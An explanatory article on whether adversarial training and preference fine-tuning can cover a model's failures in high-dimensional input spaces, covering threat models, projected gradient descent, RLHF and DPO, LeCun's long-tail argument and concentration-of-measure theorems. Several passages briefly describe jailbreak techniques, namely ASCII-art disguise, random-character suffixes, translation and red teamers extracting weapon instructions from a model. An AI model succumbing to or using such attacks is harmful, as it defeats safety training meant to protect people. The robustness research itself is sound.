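# Whether robustness training over input space can cover a model's failure modes in high-dimensional settings

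## What would it mean for training to cover a model's failures?

Robustness training is a group of methods for making a machine-learning model behave correctly on inputs it would otherwise get wrong. In adversarial training, which was developed mainly for image classifiers, developers search for such inputs and train the model on them with the correct answers. In preference-based fine-tuning, a standard step in building chatbots, people or a trained judge model compare the chatbot's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

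The number of possible inputs is so large that training includes almost none of them. Some critics, most prominently the computer scientist Yann LeCun, conclude that such training can never cover all the ways a model can fail. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "cover" means, because a model can respond correctly to inputs it was not trained on. For example, the ordinary image classifier that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) correctly labelled 95.2% of the photographs in a separate test set. Coverage here means the extent to which training makes a model behave correctly on the inputs that matter, including those it was not trained on. A failure mode is a kind of error that many different inputs can trigger, such as a chatbot's readiness to answer a forbidden question once the user disguises it.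 Training covers that failure mode only if the chatbot also refuses when the question is disguised in ways the training did not include.

### Inputs as points in a space

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. An image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 3,072 numbers, and one of 224 by 224 takes 150,528. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, just as two numbers fix a place on a map. The space for a given image size contains every photograph anyone could take at that size, as well as every pattern of coloured static. The distance between two points roughly measures how different the two pictures are.

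A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Its input space is the set of all token sequences up to the maximum length it accepts. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this space as discrete and virtually infinite. It is discrete because there are no intermediate values between tokens, so a developer cannot change a word by 1% the way they can make a pixel 1% redder. Distance between sequences is also a poor guide to meaning, because two sequences with little in common can look like the same request to a person. In an example from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot provides harmful information that it withholds when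 the user types the word normally.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately chosen or altered so that the model errs, though a person would not. Researchers knew by 2004 that such inputs could fool spam filters. In 2013 two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently worked out how to produce them efficiently from the model's gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each number in the input rose slightly. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits classified 99.2% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a single gradient-based alteration of each image.

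Any claim to resist such attacks needs a threat model, which states what changes an attacker may make to the input and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also includes the attacker's goal. A malware author, for instance, gains only when a malicious program is classified as harmless. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the model and its defences, while a "black-box" attacker can at most send queries and see the results. Evaluators usually assume a white-box attacker, since a defence that withstands one should also withstand attackers who know less. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds computing effort to the threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, warns that success rates measured under different threat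 models cannot be compared.

For images, the attacker must usually stay within a norm ball, the set of all points within a fixed distance of the original picture. A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The most common one measures only the largest change to any single number, and the most common limit is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in a small image at once, raising some and lowering others, and a person will usually notice nothing. Each value has 17 possible settings, so the number of altered versions of one such image is about 3,780 digits long, far too many to check one by one.

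The limit exists because without it an attacker could change what the picture shows. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker allowed to change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier could then label it correctly. Real attackers don't have to stay within a norm ball, and Carlini and colleagues call the threat model highly limited. They defend it as a minimum because a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

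Prompts have no accepted equivalent. The right label for a picture depends on the picture, so replacing a cat with a dog doesn't count as an attack. Rando and colleagues observe that a chatbot, by contrast, should never give a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. Any prompt that makes a model give answers its safety training should have prevented can therefore count as a jailbreak, and researchers almost never limit the attacker's wording.

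### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so as to lower its average loss, a score that grows as the output departs from the right answer. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as the same task with an opponent inserted:

$$\min_{w}\ \operatorname*{average}_{\text{pictures } x}\Big[\,\max_{\text{allowed } \delta}\ \mathrm{loss}_w(x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

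Here w stands for the weights, x for a picture from the ordinary data, y for its correct label and δ for a perturbation that the threat model allows. For each picture, the formula takes the allowed perturbation that does the most damage. It then averages that damage over all pictures and selects the weights that make the average as small as possible. If the average were almost zero, no allowed perturbation would make the model mislabel a picture.

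Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers put a search in its place. The standard one is projected gradient descent. For 32 by 32 photographs with a limit of 8, a training step in the 2017 experiments went as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each to a random point inside its ball.
2. Compute, for every number in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it by 2 in the harmful direction.
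3. If a number has strayed more than 8 from its original value, bring it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
4. Repeat the move and the projection until the picture has taken seven such steps.
5. Feed the altered pictures to the network with their original, correct labels, and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them.

For a colour value of 120, the search might start at 125, move to 127 and then 129, and return to 128, where it stays as long as the gradient points upward. The seven rounds of search need seven gradient computations before the one that updates the weights, so a training step takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

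Danskin's theorem, a classical result, shows that correcting the model on the worst picture found will lower the worst-case loss if the loss function is smooth and the search finds the exact maximum. Neural networks of this kind are not smooth and the search is only approximate, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily.

The quality of the search matters a great deal. One attack needs less computation than the multi-step search because it takes a single large step. At large perturbation limits, networks trained against this attack learned to handle the narrow set of images it produces but had no resistance to the multi-step search. Training fixed the errors that the single-step attack found but left nearby errors inside the same ball.

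### How preference-based fine-tuning works

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large collection of writing, and then put it through post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into fine-tuning on instructions with example answers, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Developers use preferences where a program can't check whether an answer is good.

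The model first produces two answers to each prompt in a collection. The answers differ because the model picks each token at random, choosing likelier tokens more often. An annotator, or another model with written instructions, then marks the better answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to train on these comparisons.

The older way trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

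$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

With a gap of one point, annotators should choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and with a gap of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The language model then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximises is the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting point:

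$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the language model being trained, π_ref is the model it started from, D_KL measures how much the two differ in the answers they are likely to give, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers the reward model scores accurately. It also stops the model from producing only a handful of answers that happen to score well.

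The newer way, direct preference optimization, needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It applies a loss to the language model itself. For a given prompt, divide the probability that the model in training gives answer y by the probability that the starting model gives it, and call the logarithm of that ratio g(y). The loss on one comparison is then:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

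Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is largest when the model ranks the rejected answer higher.

Both versions average over prompts that somebody collected, and neither has anything like the inner maximum of adversarial training, which would pick out the prompt on which the model does worst. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes an offline form, with a fixed set of comparisons, from an online form, in which developers collect more during training. Online collection lets annotators judge answers that the original model would hardly ever have given, but only to prompts that somebody chose. Developers therefore have to search for bad prompts separately,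 and according to Rando and colleagues they do this mostly by training on attacks already known to succeed.

### Encoders and latent space

A neural network computes intermediate lists of numbers, called representations, between its input and its output. The space of these representations is the latent space. An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns an input into a representation. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, has one encoder for each. Its image encoder turns 150,528 numbers into a far shorter list, and training brings the representation of a photograph of a cat close to that of the words "a photo of a cat". To classify a picture, the software compares its representation with those of several descriptions and picks the most similar. Some researchers hope to get further by working in latent space because an encoder can drop detail that does not matter, such as the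 exact position of each blade of grass. Latent adversarial training perturbs representations instead of the input, and LeCun's proposed architecture, JEPA, makes its predictions in latent space. But having an encoder does not in itself protect a model from adversarial examples, which fool CLIP too, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

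### Three meanings of coverage

People who disagree about whether training can cover a model's failures are often arguing about different claims. The narrowest is that, under a single threat model, the classifier correctly labels ordinary photographs and every version of them within 8/255. The min-max formula expresses this claim. Testers attack the model and report its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried. As Salvatore and colleagues explain, that figure is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it. A lower bound requires a proof. In randomized smoothing, a classifier votes over many noisy copies of a picture, and a wide enough majority guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result. Formal verification instead checks the network's arithmetic for a whole region of inputs at once. Vassilev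 and colleagues report that smoothing lowers accuracy and certifies only some of the test inputs, and that verification scales poorly to large networks.

A developer may also hope that training against some kinds of attack will protect a model against others. This matters for defending against real attackers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers went through 4,600 pages that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images instead of running gradient searches, and a norm ball excludes most changes of that sort. Training can also fail to protect against larger perturbations of the same kind. The handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained against perturbations of up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, lost accuracy sharply soon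 after the perturbations passed that size.

Evidence for this broader claim has to come from attacks kept out of training, preferably ones designed by people who want the defence to fail. This evidence will always be weaker than evidence about photographs, because a tester can draw test photographs at random from the same source as the training photographs and estimate an error rate for the rest. Future attacks cannot be sampled this way, so success against five unfamiliar kinds of attack gives no error rate for a sixth. Under the convention Carlini and colleagues recommend, an attack outside the stated threat model is useful to know about but does not count as breaking the defence. A developer and a critic can therefore both be right when one says the defence stands and the other says the model is easy to fool.

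The broadest claim covers every possible input. This is hard to state for image classifiers unless they can decline to answer, because most points in the input space are static and have no correct label. It makes more sense for chatbots, since some answers are unacceptable after any prompt. Establishing it would require a proof over the whole input space, or a system built so that it cannot produce the bad output; testing a sample of prompts would not be enough. A proof needs an exact statement of what it proves, and Rando and colleagues stress that "harmful" has no formal definition. Vassilev and colleagues add that, according to some theoretical results, fully robust systems may be mathematically impossible without further assumptions. Narrower claims can still be true if the broadest one fails. For example, a classifier might withstand every perturbation within 8/255 and still misread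 a road sign with a few stickers on it.

A single error refutes any such claim, but failing to find errors proves little. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. They give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. Yet a service that handled a billion such cases a day would run into it about once a day, and an attacker who knew where to look could trigger it at will.

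Deliberate search is much better than random testing at finding rare errors, but how much we learn when it finds none depends on how strong the search was. The same adversarially trained photograph classifier from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. They also restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching similar losses. They took this as good evidence that gradient methods would not find much worse, but granted that isolated points with far higher loss could still exist. Some defences defeat the search without removing the errors. They distort the gradient so that it no longer points towards the bad inputs, but an attacker who estimates the right direction by other means can still find them. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that got past 13 published defences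 by adapting its attacks to them.

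## Why might training on inputs never reach most failures?

Training can correct only the errors that developers find by searching, and others similar enough to them. Yann LeCun argues that this will never be enough for chatbots. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was chief AI scientist at Meta, and now chairs AMI Labs, which is building an alternative to language models. He made the argument at length in a March 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

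Fridman had asked why language models make things up. LeCun answered that a model writes one token at a time, and each token carries some risk of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If that risk is always e, regardless of the earlier tokens, an answer of n tokens stays reasonable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With a risk of 1%, the probability is about 37% for an answer of 100 tokens and one in 23,000 for an answer of 1,000. LeCun called the independence assumption very strong. The assumption can't be even roughly right at such error rates, because models now write long programs that work. Nam (2026) reports in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* that LeCun told an audience in Seoul this October that language models excel at coding and mathematics.

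Fine-tuning came up in the interview as the remedy for this drift. LeCun's case against the remedy goes roughly as follows:

1. The set of possible prompts is enormous.
2. People tend to ask similar things, so developers can collect and fine-tune for perhaps 80% of the questions a model will get.
3. All the prompts used in training still make up a tiny part of the possible ones.
4. On a prompt that is neither in the training data nor similar to anything there, nothing controls the answer, and the model produces nonsense.
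5. Somebody will reach such prompts, either an ordinary user with an unusual question or an attacker who goes looking.

LeCun concludes that developers can always fine-tune a model for more prompts but will never make it reliable that way. Fridman wondered whether a prompt has to be very strange to break a model, and LeCun gave two examples. In one, adding a string of apparently random characters to a prompt gets the model to answer in a way it otherwise wouldn't. In the other, someone translates a few words of an English question that the model answers well into another language and gets nonsense. Fridman then asked what fraction of the prompts people really write would break a model. LeCun gave no figure and said the problem was the "long tail", the very large number of questions that each come up very rarely.

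A long tail of rare questions is hard to cover with training examples. To use invented numbers, suppose users ask a billion kinds of question, and the second most common kind comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Developers would then need examples of about 14 million kinds to cover 80% of what people ask, about 119 million to cover 90%, and the remaining 880 million or so to cover the last tenth. This assumes that every kind of question needs its own examples. LeCun made the same assumption when he said that the fine-tuned system ends up as essentially a giant lookup table.

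LeCun repeated the argument, with more weight on cost, in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Dædalus*. He listed it as the third limitation of language models. Experts write answers for the model to learn from, and he argued that the expense becomes ridiculous as the range of questions grows. Beyond the common questions there is "always a long tail", where a system that had seemed very smart suddenly looks stupid because nobody trained it on a particular version of the question. His argument here doesn't involve attackers. He also granted that a computer can check the output when it is a program or a mathematical proof. Developers then don't need an expert to write each answer, so the cost argument is much weaker for those tasks.

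Another of LeCun's remarks from Seoul is harder to reconcile with the argument. 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he dismissed fears of AI taking over and said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Yet in an earlier talk in Paris, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe by design and "not by fine-tuning". The positions are compatible if he meant only that fine-tuning works on the dangerous questions people usually ask. Refusing may also be easier to teach than answering, since one response fits every dangerous question while each ordinary question needs its own answer. But the 2024 argument implies that there will always be some dangerous prompt that the model fails to recognise as dangerous, and an attacker needs only one.

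### The gap that red teams leave

In *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* (2024), MIT researcher Stephen Casper argued that language models have far too many possible inputs for anyone to check them one by one. Red teams, which attack a model to find its failures, therefore use rules of thumb to look for the failures that matter most, and he argued that there will always be some that developers don't foresee. His example was Cygnet, a model that Gray Swan AI had released about a week before he spoke. He considered it very robust, but within about a day red teamers had used simple prompting strategies to get instructions for Molotov cocktails out of it.

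Casper's claim is weaker than LeCun's and easier to defend. Even if LeCun's premise is wrong and a model behaves well on nearly every prompt it has never seen, it could still have a few failures that no red team has thought of. But a developer can infer little about the danger just from knowing that a gap exists, because the danger depends on how many failures remain, how bad they are and how easily someone could find them. Casper therefore set out to shrink the gap and find ways to infer its size.

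Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, and it can also estimate how many kinds of failure red teams have missed. Suppose one red team finds 40 kinds of failure and another, working independently, finds 50, of which 20 are also on the first team's list. The second team has found half of the first team's list. If it also found half of all the kinds that exist, there are about 100 in total, and both teams have missed about 30. But red teams read the same papers and try the same tricks, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate comes out too low. The method also can't count kinds of failure that neither team's techniques could reveal.

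To try to get around this, Casper borrows an idea from structural engineering, where a building may have to withstand five times the greatest load its designers expect. He suggests disturbing a language model's internal activations or weights, in the hope that a model that withstands this will also withstand prompts nobody foresaw.

### How large the untouched part is

LeCun's premises about size are easy to check. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which is a realistic size, and prompts of exactly 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence. There are 100,000 choices for each position, so the number of prompts is

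$$100{,}000^{20} = (10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}.$$

For comparison, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026) reports LeCun's estimate that a typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, close to all the text publicly available on the internet. That much text contains at most 20 trillion distinct 20-token sequences. Even if every sequence counted as a prompt, training would have covered at most two in every 10⁸⁷ possible prompts of that length.

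Most of those 10¹⁰⁰ sequences are gibberish that no one would type, so the comparison exaggerates the problem for ordinary users. But even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each position, there would be 10²⁰ prompts, and the training text would contain at most one in five million of them.

With images, one might hope to do better by covering regions instead of single points, since adversarial training tries to correct the model on a whole norm ball around each picture. Under the usual limit of 8/255 that ball is a box spanning 16 of the 255 steps in each colour value, so it takes 16 boxes to cover the range of a single number. Covering every combination of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image takes

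$$16^{3072} \approx 10^{3700}$$

boxes. Imagine a developer with a billion training photographs whose model is perfectly robust in the box around each one. As a decimal, the fraction of the space covered would begin with about 3,690 zeros. Here too most of the space is static, but nobody knows how to list the boxes that contain recognisable pictures, and there is no reason to expect few enough of them to train on one at a time.

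### Why the numbers don't settle it

A model can be right about inputs outside the regions it was trained on, so these numbers do not settle the question. The ordinary photograph classifier from the 2017 experiments was right about most of its test pictures. Two separate photographs almost always differ by more than 8 steps in at least one of their 3,072 values, so hardly any of the test pictures can have been inside a box around a training picture. The classifier got them right because it had learned something that applied outside the boxes.

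A short calculation from learning theory shows how this can happen. Suppose a learner chooses among N possible rules for labelling pictures and keeps one that is right on all m training examples. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of pictures from the source that supplied the examples. A given bad rule gets m random examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, so the probability that any bad rule survives is at most

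$$N(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules and ε at 1%, 70,000 examples push this below one in 30,000. The number of possible pictures appears nowhere in the formula. What matters is how many rules the learner has to choose from, and a single rule can give an answer for every point in the space. (The formula is too pessimistic for real networks. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each would need over two billion examples by this reckoning, and in practice such networks do well with far fewer.)

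LeCun's own favourite examples also imply that seeing only a tiny part of the possible inputs isn't what makes a learner unreliable. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he contrasted language models with a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours. Those hours include almost none of the traffic scenes the driver will ever meet. The systems LeCun wants to build would learn from video, where the space of inputs is even larger, so if low coverage were enough to make language models unreliable, it would make those systems unreliable too. In the same interview, he praised language models because a single system can learn to translate hundreds of languages in any direction. A lookup table could not do that for sentences nobody had written before.

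The argument rests on the premise that nothing controls the model's behaviour away from its training data. LeCun allowed for some generalisation by exempting prompts similar to the trained ones, but he did not say what makes two prompts similar, and the premise means little without a definition. If similar prompts are those with nearly the same wording, the premise is false, because models regularly give sensible answers to questions in wording that was not in their training data. If any prompt the model handles well counts as similar, the premise is true by definition and predicts nothing. To make the premise worth testing, people need to set the standard of similarity before they see how the model does. For example, they could count a prompt as dissimilar if it uses a language or a kind of disguise that was absent from training.

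LeCun's premise, as he stated it, is too strong for ordinary questions. If fine-tuning covered 80% of what people ask and the rest produced nonsense, someone who asked ten questions a day would get nonsense about twice a day. No widely used chatbot in 2026 fails nearly that often. Either developers have covered far more than 80%, which is unlikely because rare questions are so expensive to cover, or training on some questions has improved the answers to many others.

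The guarantee from learning theory doesn't cover attackers, because it holds only for inputs from the same source as the training examples. A rule that is wrong on 1% of such inputs passes the test with ε at 1%, wherever in the space its errors lie. The errors might be grouped in one unusual region, or scattered so finely that every ordinary picture has one close by. The scattered case would strongly support LeCun's premise, and it is compatible with excellent test accuracy. For instance, the ordinary handwritten-digit classifier from the 2017 experiments was almost perfect until someone altered the images.

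Failure on new kinds of attack would also support the premise. A developer could train a chatbot to refuse forbidden requests under five kinds of disguise, then test it on a sixth. If the sixth works as often as it did before training, the chatbot has learned to handle only the first five. If it works much less often, the training has carried over to a different kind of disguise, which the premise rules out. The developer would also have to check that the chatbot still answers harmless questions, because a chatbot that refuses everything would pass the test too.

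Such a result could refute the premise and still leave the model open to attack. Suppose the sixth disguise succeeded 60% of the time before training and 5% afterwards. Most of the benefit has carried over, and a casual user who tries the disguise once will probably fail. But an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that attacker's overall chance of success to 1%, training would have to cut the success rate per attempt to about one in 10,000.

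## Why do errors lie close to ordinary inputs in high dimensions?

An ordinary image classifier gets nearly every test photograph right but fails on barely altered copies, so its errors must be very rare and yet close to almost every input. In two or three dimensions, this would be possible only if the errors were scattered finely across the whole space. In thousands of dimensions, a single compact region of errors is enough, because of an effect called concentration of measure.

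### Concentration of measure on a sphere

The squares of a point's coordinates on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1. If the point is random and has n coordinates, each square averages 1/n, and a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. On such a sphere with three coordinates, like a globe, a tenth of the surface lies within 0.1 of the plane through the equator. With 500 coordinates, about 97% of it does. With 150,528, the number of values in a 224 by 224 colour image, 99.99% of the surface lies within 0.01 of that plane.

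The same holds for any other way of cutting the sphere in half. If one half is red, almost every point in the other half is a short step away from red. Changing the shape of the red region doesn't help. Isoperimetric inequalities are theorems about how little a set can grow when its border moves outwards, and one of them shows that no region covering half the sphere grows more slowly than a half sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use it to show that such a region, together with all points within a distance ε of it, covers at least this share of the surface:

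$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

With 500 dimensions and ε at 0.2, it misses at most about 3 points in 100,000.

### Errors that are rare but always near

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), better known by its earlier title "Adversarial Spheres", Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied a task whose geometry they knew exactly. A network had to tell whether a point came from a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million random points, it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The researchers then used a gradient search to look for mistakes, starting from random points and returning to the sphere after every step, so every point they found was an ordinary member of its class with a known correct label. On the inner sphere, the mistakes were an average distance of 0.18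 from the starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The same search found no mistakes with fewer than 100 dimensions.

They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere. Its errors are furthest from the average point when they all sit together in a round cap at one pole. Each coordinate roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the cap has to begin at a height of z(μ)/√n, where z(μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. Most of the sphere lies near the equator, so the average distance d to the nearest error is at most about

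$$d\approx\frac{z(\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For an error rate of one in a million, z is 4.75, which gives

$$\frac{4.75}{\sqrt{500}}\approx 0.21 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4.75}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx 0.012.$$

Two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. If pictures behaved like points on the larger of these spheres, a picture with colour values around 128 would be about 1.6 steps per value from an error, well inside the usual limit of 8.

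Making errors rarer barely increases the distance to the nearest one. In 500 dimensions, lowering the error rate to one in a billion increases that distance from 0.21 to 0.27. Keeping the nearest error 0.3 away, the gap between the two spheres, would require an error rate of about one in 100 billion in 500 dimensions and below one in 10²⁹⁰⁰ in 150,528 dimensions.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of various sizes. The networks' nearest errors were about as far from ordinary inputs as the formula allows, so rearranging the same number of errors would hardly have made the networks more robust.

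The limit doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers exist for this task. A rule that separates the spheres at a distance of 1.15 from the centre withstands any change smaller than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another rule that uses only the distances between data points. Points on the inner sphere are nearly all about 1.41 apart and those on the outer sphere about 1.84, and a small perturbation hardly changes these distances.

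Ordinary training has trouble finding such a rule, and the simplest of the three designs shows why. Its boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and it is perfect if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, they all did. With a million training points, most fell outside this range, yet the network made no mistakes on 20 million test points. On a typical point, the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small cancel out, but an attacker can pick a point where they don't. When a network started at a perfect solution and was trained further, its average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. Errors this rare hardly affect the average loss, so training that lowers it can create them.

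### When even a perfect classifier has errors nearby

Shafahi and colleagues asked whether some data would defeat every classifier, including one that labels all ordinary inputs correctly. They scaled each colour value to lie between 0 and 1, so that all possible images fill a cube. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each label. At least one region covers no more than half of the cube.
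2. Everything outside that region covers at least half, so the points within a short distance ε of the outside make up nearly the whole cube.
3. Pictures that are safe from attack must lie inside the region and further than ε from its edge, which leaves them very little volume.
4. Unless the pictures of that class crowd into this small volume, the classifier gets most of them wrong or has an error within ε of them.

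If U is the highest density of the class, where an even spread over the cube has a density of 1, the share of its pictures that are misclassified or have an error within ε is at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

For an evenly spread class and a distance of 2, that is all but about 3 pictures in 10 million. The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, but as that number grows, a distance of 2 becomes smaller relative to the distance between typical points. Two random points in the cube are about 23 apart in 3,072 dimensions and about 158 apart in 150,528.

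This theorem counts every change that flips the classifier's label as an attack, even one that actually turns a 3 into an 8. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, count only changes that leave the true label unchanged. They study linear classifiers on data that are normally distributed in every direction. If a classifier's weights have a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, it is right about 95% of the time. By their formula, a change of this kind that is a tenth as long as the input can still flip its answer on 57% of inputs in 3,072 dimensions, and on practically all of them in 150,528. As the dimension grows, only a classifier that matches the truth exactly is safe from these attacks.

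The inevitability theorem is much weaker for photographs than it seems. If the attacker may change each value by up to 8/255, the guaranteed share is negative even for an evenly spread class, so the theorem gives no guarantee under the most common threat model. At a distance of 2, the guarantee also disappears once U reaches about 3.6 million, which happens if a class's pictures use only half the range of 22 of their 3,072 values. Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

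They also doubted that the number of dimensions was the cause. Enlarging every pixel of a handwritten digit into a block of identical pixels multiplies the number of dimensions, but they proved that the limit on robustness stays the same relative to the size of the image. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 have 3,136 values, about as many as a small colour photograph, but photograph classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attributed this to photographs being more varied and spread over more of the space of possible images.

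### Real images occupy a tiny part of the space

The main objection to these theorems is that real pictures of cats look nothing like random points in a cube. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) showed in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is strongly localised, meaning that nearly all of its pictures lie in an exponentially small part of the space. This is because a region in many dimensions has almost all its volume near its edge. Shrinking the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1% leaves only about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of its volume, and a class that is safe from changes of that size has to fit into what remains.

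Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class occupies its own region and the regions are far enough apart. Localisation alone isn't enough, because two classes could lie in the same small region. In one of their examples, one class sits within 0.1 of a single point on a sphere and the other spreads evenly over the rest. A flat cut between them is robust because nearly all of the second class lies far from that point, near the equator. The density of the first class has no upper limit, so Shafahi's theorem gives no guarantee here. The proof doesn't give a general method for finding a robust classifier from training data. Pal and colleagues cite human vision as evidence that one exists for natural images.

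Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap for handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits but lay an average of 6.59 away from the digits. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average. A small error rate therefore doesn't force errors to be that close to the digits, and training could move them farther away.

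Concentration of measure still applies to real photographs when random noise is added to them. The noise spreads evenly in all directions, so the noisy copies of a single photograph behave much like points on a sphere, however localised the photographs themselves are. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies an isoperimetric inequality to such noise. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to all 3,072 values of a photograph, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, then at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error. The noise itself moves the photograph by about 5.5. A developer who wants to push errors away from noisy photographs therefore has to make errors under noise extremely rare. The clean photograph, at the centre of the noisy copies, may be further from an error than they are.

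### Changing the resolution and nothing else

Images of digits and photographs differ in content as well as dimension, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, separated the two effects by shrinking the same high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and synthetic images that the classifier had to trace to one of ten image generators. The four sizes, three image sets, four network designs and four training or defence methods gave 192 networks. The paper also corrected an exponent in Shafahi's formula, which appears above in its corrected form.

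The researchers first checked whether the theories' assumptions hold on such data. For each class, they calculated the volume of the smallest box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. At 32 by 32 pixels, the average box for a class of seeds took up about one part in 10¹⁰⁶⁷ of the unit cube, and the share fell even faster than exponentially as the resolution rose. For classes this localised, the inevitability theorem is useless at the perturbation sizes that fool networks in practice. The exact volumes are uncertain because the researchers made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals. But the volumes are so far below what the theorem needs that better estimates would be unlikely to change this. The researchers did not establish that the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist,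 which they consider generally intractable for real images.

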